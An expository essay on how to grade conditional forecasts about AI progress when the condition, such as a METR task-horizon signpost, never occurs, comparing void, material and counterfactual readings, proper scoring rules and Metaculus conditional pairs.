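# Scoring conditional AI forecasts when the condition never occurs

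## What a signpost forecast claims and the four ways it can end

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens first. In forecasts about artificial intelligence, that condition is often a signpost, an observable event or threshold that a forecaster names in advance as a sign that a later outcome will follow. The usual form is "if X fires by date D, then Y by date Z", where X is the signpost, Y is the outcome, and X fires if events meet its stated criterion by D. This form is attractive because the outcomes people care about most are years away, while a signpost may be checkable within months. But if X never fires, people usually drop the forecast without grading it, so a forecaster can attach a dramatic Y to an unlikely X with little risk of being marked wrong.

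Conditional forecasts are easy to find in the AI writing of 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, a June essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. "If this trend holds," they write, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. Anthropic also expects that it would slow or pause its own development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and there were a working way to verify it.

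Sometimes the condition is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's year for artificial general intelligence. The institute defines this as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The year is "conditional on this occurring", where "this" is a majority of the institute's panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The panel's figures therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than the 50% a reader would infer by overlooking the condition. The 40% is approximate because it is the product of two medians.

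### The parts of the claim

A gradable signpost forecast has a signpost, a criterion for when the signpost has been reached, a judge to apply it, deadlines for X and Y, and a probability. Anthropic's sentence about the trend has few of these. Readers can't tell from it how far the doubling time may drift before the trend has stopped holding, or who would decide, and "could" is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance.

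The outcome also comes close to repeating the condition. Favaro and Clark credit Claude Opus 4.6 with 12-hour tasks in early 2026. Two doublings over eight months make that 48 hours, or six working days, so "days" follows directly from the trend. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, an essay on drawing out what experts believe, rules out pairs in which the condition and the outcome share a measurement, because the condition then carries no separate information. The sentence therefore cannot serve as a graded forecast, though this is a minor complaint against Favaro and Clark's essay, which they wrote to explain a trend.

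In an invented example, X is that an 8-hour task horizon at 80% reliability is published by the end of 2027. Y is that an AI developer reports, by the end of 2028, a sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI.

The measure in X is the task horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a given rate, here 80%. The measure in Y is the pace of a developer's research with AI divided by the pace it would have had without AI. At a ratio of two, research that would have taken a year without AI takes six months.

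The meaning of "8 hours" depends on which edition of the measure the forecaster is using. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind the estimates and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a published horizon of 8 hours could mean anything from about 3.5 to 18 hours.

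The choice of tasks matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart. He compares this with 80% horizons on real work inside AI companies, which are nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. A forecaster who writes "AI can do 8-hour tasks" therefore leaves room for a dispute that no judge could settle. Measurement may not get easier, either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

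The harder question for Y is who judges it. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's figure on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9, while Anthropic had published 1.7, without the unreleased models that METR included. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their personal speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. A simple calculation, taking 80% of the extra 0.9, puts the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling, so whether Y has happened could depend on the words "due to AI".

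It is awkward for a developer to judge whether its own work has reached a signpost. METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and loosely framed. Outsiders had to take even the autumn investigation on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of this kind, which would produce more signposts but leave developers to do the measuring. People can also disagree about whether a developer has already crossed a threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration"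 line in its own safety policy. Favaro and Clark want the same details settled for a pause in AI development, and say any credible one must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

A single probability has to cover both a horizon that reaches 8 hours in January 2027, which leaves almost two years for Y to follow, and one that gets there in December, which leaves only one. If a horizon of 8 hours is first published in February 2028, it comes too late and X has not occurred, though some graders would give such a near miss partial weight. The wording must also specify whether Y counts if it comes before X. In the invented example it does, as long as it comes by the end of 2028.

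### Forecasters A and B

Two invented forecasters put numbers on the example. Forecaster A gives X a probability of 0.6 and forecaster B gives it 0.1. On everything else they agree: Y has a probability of 0.9 if X fires (the if branch) and 0.2 if X does not (the if-not branch). The overall probability of Y follows from these three numbers:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X)

For A that is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2023) introduced paired questions of this type, it noted that two people can agree on how likely each of two events is and still disagree widely about how the events are related. A and B instead agree on how Y depends on X, but expect different futures because they disagree about how likely X is.

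Some real forecasters hold views similar to each of the two positions on X. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on 8-hour software tasks. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A is bolder than all three medians.

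In the invented story, neither X nor Y has happened by the end of 2028. The story serves to compare grading methods, and real events give little reason to expect this outcome. The institute's report lists the best 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. That is about 1.4 doublings short of 8 hours, or five and a half months at the pace Anthropic describes.

### Turning a probability into a score

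A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast's probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its maximum is zero, and higher is better. The same forecast of 0.9 scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if the event happens and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if it does not. The two rules diverge near certainty. A forecaster who said 0.99 and was wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, but a log score of −4.6, and the log penalty for being wrong grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 1. Molly dislikes the Brier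 score for theoretical reasons but concedes that the two seldom differ much in practice.

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that Y has a 0.9 chance. Reporting 0.9 gives an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Reporting 1 gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which is worse, and reporting 0.8 also gives 0.10. The expected log score is −0.325 for reporting 0.9 and −0.470 for reporting 0.99, which is again worse.

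Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe. If the score were the distance between forecast and event, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.9 would expect an error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 by reporting 0.9, but only 0.10 by reporting certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and used a set of proper scores to check that the new estimates predicted better.

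### The four endings

Once both deadlines have passed, a signpost forecast has ended in one of four ways. In the table, c is the probability of Y if X fires, and d is the probability of Y if X does not fire. The scores are for the 0.9 probability that A and B both gave to "Y if X".

| Ending | Chance of this ending | Brier score of the 0.9 | Log score of the 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | P(X) × c | 0.01 | −0.105 |
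| X without Y | P(X) × (1 − c) | 0.81 | −2.303 |
| Y without X | P(not X) × d | none | none |
| Neither | P(not X) × (1 − d) | none | none |

The claim under test is c, which appears only in the rows where X fires, so the other rows can't test it. Changing c in A's forecast from 0.9 to 0.1 would make Y unlikely after X, but the chance of "neither" would stay at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Seeing that neither event happened therefore gives an observer no evidence about which value of c is better.

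The argument depends on c and d being separate judgements. If a forecaster derived both from one theory of how AI research speeds up, evidence against d is some evidence against the theory and so, indirectly, against c.

When Y happens without X, only the if-not forecast can be scored, though this is the ending where people are most tempted to grade the if forecast too. Suppose a developer reports a sustained doubling in 2028 although no published horizon ever reached 8 hours. A and B might feel vindicated because they had talked about a doubling, but they gave Y only a 0.2 probability without X. The doubling therefore counts against their if-not forecast and doesn't test their if forecast. It may also be evidence that the horizon was a poor signpost. Metaculus works through a similar case, in which Microsoft's Bing fails to reach 5% of the search market and Alphabet's value still falls below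 $1 trillion. It scores the if-not forecast and leaves the if forecast unscored.

If the outcome is "neither", nothing happens that could even look like a result. A and B each made a strong claim about what would follow an 8-hour horizon, and neither claim can be scored. By their own estimates, though, A's claim had a 60% chance of being tested and B's had a 10% chance. Collecting ten tests of a 0.9 claim, enough for a rough first look at whether Y follows nine times in ten, would take about 17 forecasts like A's or about 100 like B's.

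## Whether a failed condition makes the claim true, void or still open

By the end of 2028 no 8-hour horizon has appeared, and the 0.9 that A and B both gave to "Y if X" has no score. Treating the claim as untested is only one way to grade it. In elementary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found the theory of subjective probability, compared a conditional whose condition fails to a bet that is called off. Under the theories of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), the claim can still be right or wrong, depending on what would have happened if X had been true. The three readings agree when X occurs, so a grader has to choose between them only when it doesn't.

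| Ending | Material reading | Called-off bet | Counterfactual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | true | won | right |
| X without Y | false | lost | wrong |
| Y without X | true | void | depends on what would have happened |
| Neither | true | void | depends on what would have happened |

### The material reading

Logic textbooks define "if X then Y" as "either not X, or Y". This is the material conditional, and it is false only if X happens without Y. A grader who follows this definition must give A and B full credit for a claim about the effects of something that never happened.

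The definition has some intuitive support. Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, starts by observing that people naturally say "if P then Q" in the same circumstances in which they would say "either not P or Q". Someone who is sure that either the horizon will stay below 8 hours or research will double in speed seems entitled to say that if the horizon reaches 8 hours, research will double in speed. The material reading also lets the grader settle every case from the observed facts, without speculating. It works well for promises, since a company that promises to pause if its rivals pause hasn't broken its promise while they carry on.

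For forecasts, though, it is easy to exploit. The probability of the material conditional is

P(not X or Y) = 1 − P(X) × P(not Y if X)

Suppose a forecaster gives X a probability of 0.1 and gives Y a probability of 0.2 if X occurs. The material conditional "if X then Y" then has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the forecaster would probably get credit for it despite thinking Y is unlikely after X. The opposite claim, "if X then not Y", has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. A forecaster who published both claims would have a 90% chance of being marked right on both, since both are true whenever X fails.

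The excess over the forecaster's real belief, here 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72, always equals P(not X) × P(not Y if X). It is therefore largest when the condition is improbable and the outcome is unlikely to follow from it, as is typical of dramatic, implausible claims.

A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this. If a platform resolves the claim as a material conditional and applies the Brier score, the forecaster expects a score of 0.592 from reporting 0.2 and a lower, better score of 0.074 from reporting 0.92. The scoring rule is working correctly, because 0.92 is the forecaster's honest probability for the event being graded, but the platform has chosen the wrong event to grade.

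The material reading also makes disagreement odd, because denying a conditional then means asserting that X is true and Y is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* points out that a person can deny "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" without being committed to God's existence. On the material reading, a critic who rejected B's claim would be predicting that the 8-hour horizon will arrive and that no doubling will follow, and would be marked wrong if the horizon never arrived.

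Jackson responded to such cases by keeping the material definition of truth but holding that people are entitled to assert "if X then Y" only when Y is probable given X. That may be a good account of ordinary speech. But a grader wants to know whether the forecaster was entitled to make the claim, and on Jackson's account material truth doesn't settle that, because entitlement depends on P(Y if X).

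### The called-off bet

*Betting on conditionals* (Politzer, Over and Baratgin, 2010) traces the alternative to de Finetti and to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who reached similar views independently. Ramsey pictured two people arguing about the conditional "if X, then Y". They add X hypothetically to what they know and argue from there about Y, so they are fixing their degrees of belief in Y given X. Ramsey held that if X turns out to be false, those degrees of belief are "void".

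The American philosopher W. V. Quine wrote in 1950 that someone who says "if X then Y" asserts Y on condition that X holds, and that if X proves false, it is as if the speaker had asserted nothing. *Indicative conditionals*, a paper on the logic of assertion, credits Quine with the resulting rule that a conditional has the same truth value as its "then" part unless its "if" part is false, in which case it has none. Nuel Belnap later built a formal logic of conditional assertion.

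Politzer and colleagues illustrate the bet with seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black rounds and one white round. Mary bets Peter one euro that if a randomly drawn chip is square, it is black. She wins a euro with probability 3/7, loses one with probability 1/7 and gets her money back if the chip is round, so her average gain is about 29 cents. For the bet to be fair, she would have to stake three euros against Peter's one, because 3/7 × 1 − 1/7 × 3 = 0. Odds of three to one correspond to a probability of 0.75, the share of square chips that are black.

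The round chips have no effect on these odds. If someone added a hundred more of them, Mary and Peter would call off nearly every bet, but three to one would still be fair. Similarly, A and B could both accept odds of nine to one that Y will follow X, even if they disagree completely about how likely X is. The best reason to grade forecasts as called-off bets is that this separates the claim about the link between X and Y from the forecaster's opinion of X.

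Edgington (1986) argues that no statement of fact is equivalent to asserting Y on the supposition of X. For any statement someone proposes, a person could in some situations accept it and reject the conditional, or the other way round. A forecaster who gives 0.92 to "not X or Y" and 0.2 to "Y if X", for example, accepts the first and rejects the second. If Edgington is right, a grader will find no fact that makes the conditional true after X has failed.

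A grader needs to separate "void" from "still open", which can be confused. *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables* (Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues, 2018) describes de Finetti's third value as a temporary state of ignorance that lasts until the facts are known. His fuller tables use that same value both for a condition that is still uncertain and for one that has failed. A's claim is open in mid-2027, because an 8-hour horizon may yet appear, but void in January 2028, when waiting longer won't settle it.

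The main objection to the called-off bet is that forecasters can still make bold claims about an improbable X without penalty. Careful forecasters also go unrewarded. Mary had the better side of her bet, but when the chip is round she gets back only her euro, without the 29 cents she could expect to gain. As Politzer and colleagues note, a called-off bet may still have been a good one to make. Voiding it settles what the parties owe each other but doesn't show how well either of them judged.

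### How people grade a conditional bet

Psychologists have studied conditionals with false "if" parts since 1966, when Peter Wason reported that people tend to call such cases irrelevant. Others later named this pattern the "defective" truth table because they assumed that the material conditional was correct and the participants had misunderstood it. Politzer and colleagues tested whether people treat a conditional sentence the same way as a conditional bet.

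The researchers recruited 178 people in a French public library and divided them into six groups of about 30. Two groups judged the sentence "if the chip is square then it is black" and four judged Mary's bet. All six first estimated the chances that the sentence was true or that Mary would win. The possible answers were 3/4 for the conditional probability, 3/7 for the chance of a chip that is both square and black, and 6/7 for the material conditional. Some groups then supposed that the chip was round and said what that meant for the sentence or the bet.

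Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, repeated the experiment with 175 students in China and 197 in Japan.

| Response | France | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet called off if the chip is round | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| Sentence neither true nor false if the chip is round | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Mary's chance of winning is 3/4 | 61% | 37% | 36% |
| Mary's chance of winning is 6/7 | 2% | 1% | 4% |

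The first two rows come from groups that were offered a third option. Other French groups were offered only "win" and "lose". In these groups, 40% of participants said that Mary lost whichever round chip came up, and only 13% said that she won. Another 27% gave the third answer anyway, and one of them explained that "here there is no bet". Politzer and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the study with 234 psychology undergraduates.

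The material reading therefore has almost no support among people who judge these bets. The conditional probability was a less common answer in China and Japan, where 25% and 30% of participants included the round chips in the calculation. Many of them multiplied the chance of a square chip by the chance that a square chip is black, 4/7 × 3/4 = 3/7, although most participants in these countries called the bet off when the chip was round. "The chance that B's conditional bet wins" could likewise mean 0.9 or 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it is safer to publish the number as "the probability of Y if X happens".

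Support for the called-off bet was weaker when the task was more complicated. Baratgin, Over and Politzer (2013), in *Uncertainty and the de Finetti tables*, showed 192 students photographs of falling chips, some taken through filters that hid the shape or the colour. About 42% classified the conditional as de Finetti would. Another 35% treated it as the claim that the chip was square and black, which is false whenever the chip is round, and 13% used the material conditional. The results were similar for sentences and bets. Baratgin and colleagues consider the possibility that some of the 35% were only checking whether each picture matched the words.

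These experiments are good evidence about what people understand by a conditional bet, but weaker evidence about how to grade AI forecasts. A random draw decided whether Mary's condition held, whereas an AI forecaster can choose a condition that will almost certainly fail. And even if everyone agreed that a bet was void, that wouldn't mean a forecasting platform should keep no record of it.

### What would have happened

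After X fails to occur, people usually keep arguing about the claim "if X then Y" in different words. Baratgin, Over and Politzer use the example "if global warming continues then London will be flooded". If warming stops, that sentence is void, and people switch to the counterfactual "if global warming had continued, London would have been flooded". The uncertainty carries over to the counterfactual. The counterfactual reading is the most attractive of the three in principle, because only it could still distinguish a forecaster who understood the link between X and Y from one who did not.

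On Stalnaker's theory, "if X then Y" is true if Y holds in the possible world most like ours in which X is true. Lewis allowed for several equally similar worlds and required Y to hold in all of them. He meant his theory for sentences such as "if X had happened, Y would have happened", and kept the material reading for ordinary conditionals about the future.

Neither theory fits a probabilistic forecast. Suppose that ten worlds equally similar to ours contain a published 8-hour horizon, and that research doubles in speed in nine of them. On Lewis's theory, the claim that research would have doubled in speed is false, even though A and B's 0.9 was exactly right. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, avoids this by extending the suppositional view to counterfactuals, so that they too are matters of degree of belief. But the grader then has two probabilities and still no outcome to score either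 against.

Signposts raise a further difficulty because they can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but that doesn't mean there would have been a storm if the barometer had fallen yesterday. The easiest way to imagine the fall, with everything else unchanged, is a faulty barometer. An 8-hour horizon may be the same kind of sign. A and B could reasonably expect research to double in speed if METR published one, because the publication would show that AI was advancing quickly. But the world most like ours in which METR published one might be one where METR made a larger measurement error, which would give no reason to expect faster research. A grader who applied the counterfactual reading strictly could then mark down a forecaster who had read the evidence correctly.

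Two familiar sentences about the Kennedy assassination differ in the same way. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but far fewer accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. The forecaster made the first kind of claim, so grading it as the second would be unfair.

If the claim stays open after the condition fails, someone has to judge what would have happened. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would have survived if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would have, and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers tracked political ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. Both sides readily agreed on how easily the condition could have been different (Reagan was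 nearly assassinated in 1981), but they disagreed about what would have followed. That disagreement matters most to a grader, who is testing the link from the condition to the outcome. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

Asking people to think harder about the alternatives doesn't reliably help. When Tetlock had people imagine specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, their probabilities for the possible endings added up to far more than one. However, experts who had considered how events might have gone differently remembered their own predictions more accurately.

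Some counterfactuals are still well supported. In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that air accident investigators can't predict the next crash but can predict that replacing a faulty part will reduce crashes. Their claims rest on physics and many similar flights. So far, there are few comparable cases for AI signposts, though a grader may be able to use substitute evidence to estimate what would have happened.

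### Experts who say the conditions were not met

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years, Tetlock studied how experts defend failed predictions. In the basic method, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, experts gave ratings from 0 to 10 to three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The major finding, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". In one part of the research, experts who said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time.

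One chapter compares how far the experts changed their views after an outcome with how far their earlier probabilities implied they should have. Those who had been wrong changed too little. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists several of their defences, including that the timing was off, that the prediction nearly came true and that they had bad luck. Tetlock's catalogue also includes the defence that the prediction's conditions were never met. An economist who predicted that a reform would bring growth might say, for example, that the government never really carried out the reform. Experts who had been wrong relied on such defences much more than experts who had been right. We should expect some of that difference, because a failed prediction is evidence that its condition failed. On A's numbers, the chance that X occurred is about 87% if Y happened (0.54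 / 0.62) and about 16% if Y did not (0.06 / 0.38). But this calculation assumes that A's 0.9 is right, so A can't use it to defend the 0.9.

The defence can be correct, and Tetlock did not treat it as automatically dishonest. A and B are entitled to it because they named the 8-hour horizon and its deadline in advance, and anyone can check that nobody published one in time. A forecaster who had said only that research would double in speed by the end of 2028, and brought up the horizon afterwards, would not be entitled to it.

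How people know that the condition failed also matters. If the economist's only evidence that the reform was never real is that growth didn't come, growth has become part of the test for real reform, and no result could count against the claim. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by arguing that a published 8-hour horizon wasn't "true" 8-hour capability because research hadn't sped up.

A forecaster who defends a failed forecast of "Y if X" by pointing out that X never happened should also give up credit for it when Y happens without X. This defence doesn't cover forecasts that never depended on X, such as A's probabilities of 0.6 for X and 0.62 for Y overall, which can still be graded when X doesn't happen.

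A forecaster's record on other questions can strengthen the defence. Tetlock asked whether forecasters who correctly predicted Iraq's sectarian conflict after the American invasion also deserved more trust about what would have happened without an invasion. He thought their accuracy was some evidence in their favour. Axelrod thought skill carries over between questions that call for similar knowledge, so being right about what Washington would do is little help in predicting how Iraqis would respond.

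The defence that the condition was not met becomes less believable the more often a forecaster uses it, but only if the forecaster said the conditions were likely. Suppose A makes ten independent forecasts, gives each condition a probability of 0.6, and at most one condition is met. If A's probabilities are right, the chance of this is about 1 in 600, so the unmet conditions are strong evidence that A misjudges conditions. If B does the same with conditions at 0.1, the chance is about 74%. B can truthfully say each time that the condition was not met and was never likely to be, while almost none of B's claims about Y are tested.

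## Scoring only the branch that happened

Turning a called-off bet into a grading rule takes one step. The grader applies an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast of "Y if X" when X occurs, and enters no score when it doesn't. If q is the probability the forecaster reported, and y is 1 if Y happened and 0 if it did not, the void rule is

score = s(q, y) if X occurs, and no score otherwise

where s can be the Brier score, the log score or any other proper rule. The grader needs no opinion about what would have happened. Conditional prediction markets do the same with money by refunding all stakes when the condition fails, although refunds have their own effects on prices.

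### Why honesty still pays, but pays less

Suppose a forecaster believes that Y has probability c if X occurs. Before anyone knows whether X will occur, the expected score from reporting q is

P(X) × [c × s(q, 1) + (1 − c) × s(q, 0)]

The part in brackets is the ordinary expected score for a forecast of Y once X has occurred. Changing q doesn't change P(X), so the q that gives the best expected score in brackets also gives the best total. Under a proper rule, that q is c. This holds for any P(X) above zero, and the grader doesn't need to know P(X). A gives X a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.1, but the void rule gives both a reason to report 0.9.

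But P(X) also multiplies the expected penalty for misreporting. Under the Brier score, the bracket simplifies to (q − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term reflects the uncertainty of Y and is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so misreporting adds P(X) × (q − c)² to the expected penalty. The table shows this added penalty for someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9, an error of 0.3.

| P(X) | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, log score |
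|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.311 |
| 0.6 (forecaster A) | 0.054 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 (forecaster B) | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.0062 |

An expected penalty of 0.0018 is easy to outweigh. If the attention from a bolder forecast is worth 0.005 on the Brier scale to a forecaster, exaggerating by 0.3 benefits them whenever P(X) is below about 0.056 (0.005 / 0.09). Research that would correct an error of 0.3 also improves the expected score fifty times as much when X is certain as when P(X) is 0.02, so a forecaster trying to maximize their score will study the likely conditions and guess at the rest.

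The log score gives some protection against the most extreme claims. If the forecaster who believes 0.6 reports 0.999 instead of 0.9, the expected penalty at P(X) = 0.02 rises almost sevenfold under the log score, to 0.042, but less than doubles under the Brier score, to 0.0032. The choice of rule makes little difference against ordinary exaggeration, because P(X) shrinks both penalties in the same proportion.

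### From de Finetti's bet to a score

The void rule is much older than online forecasting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (2009), write it as a loss multiplied by an indicator, which is 1 if the condition occurs and 0 if it does not. They also state the result above, that the expected score is P(X) times the expected score given X. The squared-error version comes from de Finetti. He had first defined conditional probabilities through called-off bets, but later doubted the betting method because a bettor's stated price may depend on what the opponent is likely to think.

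In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe a bookmaker who thinks an event has a 0.50 chance but is confident that the customer would put it at 0.75. The bookmaker can post a price of 0.70 and expect the customer to buy, so the posted price doesn't reveal the bookmaker's belief. A forecaster who faces a scoring rule can't exploit a customer in this way because there isn't one.

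De Finetti also used the score to test whether a person's forecasts are consistent. A set of forecasts fails the test if some other set would score better however events turn out. Suppose a forecaster gives X a probability of 0.6, "Y if X" 0.9, and "both X and Y" only 0.3, although the first two imply 0.54. If "Y if X" is not scored when X fails, the Brier scores add up to 0.66 if both events happen, 1.06 if X happens alone and 0.45 if X fails. The consistent forecasts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 would score 0.65, 1.05 and 0.41, which is lower, and so better, in every case. Schervish and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this test also works with other continuous, strictly proper scoring rules ("strictly" means that only the honest report gets the best expected score).

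Even a conditional forecast that ends up void has to be consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts. This is a weak constraint, because a forecaster who gives probabilities of 0.6 for the condition, 0.1 for the outcome given the condition, and 0.06 for both passes the test just as well as one who gives 0.6, 0.9 and 0.54.

### What the rule can and cannot enforce

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) state this limit precisely in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They treat a conditional forecast as a set of forecasts of Y, one for each possible outcome of the condition. One of their examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections for different air-pollution scenarios. The only earlier papers they know of on scoring conditional forecasts that don't influence events are the 2009 paper and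 a 1980 paper by Kadane and four co-authors on eliciting experts' opinions for a statistical model.

A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it gives the true probability of Y in every branch that has some chance of occurring. It is counterfactually correct if it does the same in every branch that has no chance of occurring, and fully correct if it meets both conditions.

Boeken and colleagues prove that applying a strictly proper rule to the branch that occurs enforces observational correctness, since anyone who misreports a possible branch expects a worse score. It can't enforce counterfactual correctness. When P(X) is zero, the if branch's score is multiplied by zero in the expected score, so reports of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 all have the same expected score. An honest report still does as well as any other, but the forecaster has no reason to prefer it.

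"Counterfactual" has a narrower meaning here than in arguments about what would have happened. It covers only conditions that could not have occurred, so a condition that could have occurred but didn't counts as observational. X had a real chance of occurring when A and B made their forecasts, so the void rule gave them a reason to be honest, even though X didn't occur. But that incentive doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, and a forecaster can sincerely believe 0.9 when the true figure is 0.3.

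A forecaster's incentive to answer honestly depends on their own P(X). Someone who is privately sure that no 8-hour horizon will be published by the end of 2027 can predict any outcome from it and expect no penalty, even if other people think the horizon is likely. This is a weakness for AI forecasts, where a sceptic may want to say what would follow from a breakthrough they consider impossible. The proof also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect whether X occurs, which can fail when decision-makers read it.

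Dividing the score by the probability of the branch that occurred would restore the lost incentive. Boeken and colleagues credit this method to a 2011 paper by Chen and co-authors and prove that it works if every branch has some chance of occurring. At P(X) = 0.02, the grader would multiply the score by 50, which would bring the expected penalty for a 0.3 error back to 0.09. But the penalty for a 0.9 forecast that failed would rise from 0.81 to 40.5, and one rare event could determine a forecaster's score for a whole career.

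The grader would also have to know P(X) or be able to estimate it without bias. That is possible if someone draws lots to decide whether X happens, but nobody knows the true probability of an AI signpost. Using the forecaster's own stated P(X) wouldn't help, because a forecaster could shrink every Brier penalty by overstating it. I think the simpler void rule is better for signpost forecasts, provided readers remember how weak its incentive is when X is unlikely.

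### Metaculus's conditional pairs

Metaculus put the void rule into practice in February 2023 with a format called the conditional pair. A pair links two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that supplies the outcome. In the Bing and Alphabet example, the parent is whether Bing reaches a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child is whether Alphabet falls below $1 trillion by 2025.

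Each forecaster gives two probabilities for the child question, one for each answer to the parent question. The Metaculus community put Alphabet's decline at 56% if Bing reached 5% and at 44% if it did not. Once the child resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that occurred. A forecaster who had copied both community figures would score as follows.

| Ending | Forecast that Metaculus scores | Brier score | Log score |
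|---|---|---|---|
| Bing reaches 5%, Alphabet falls | 56%, resolved yes | 0.194 | −0.580 |
| Bing reaches 5%, Alphabet does not fall | 56%, resolved no | 0.314 | −0.821 |
| Bing falls short, Alphabet falls | 44%, resolved yes | 0.314 | −0.821 |
| Bing falls short, Alphabet does not fall | 44%, resolved no | 0.194 | −0.580 |

The pair has an advantage over a lone "if X then Y" because the forecaster gets a score whichever way the parent resolves, but that score may be for the less interesting claim. If A and B had entered their forecasts as a pair, the "neither" ending would give both of them a Brier score of 0.04 for saying that Y had only a 0.2 chance without X. That is a good score for predicting that nothing much would happen, but the 0.9 forecast would still be unscored.

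The incentives also differ between the two branches. With P(X) at 0.1, an error of 0.3 adds 0.009 to B's expected penalty in the if branch and 0.081 in the if-not branch. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the if-not branch, although readers are probably more interested in the if branch.

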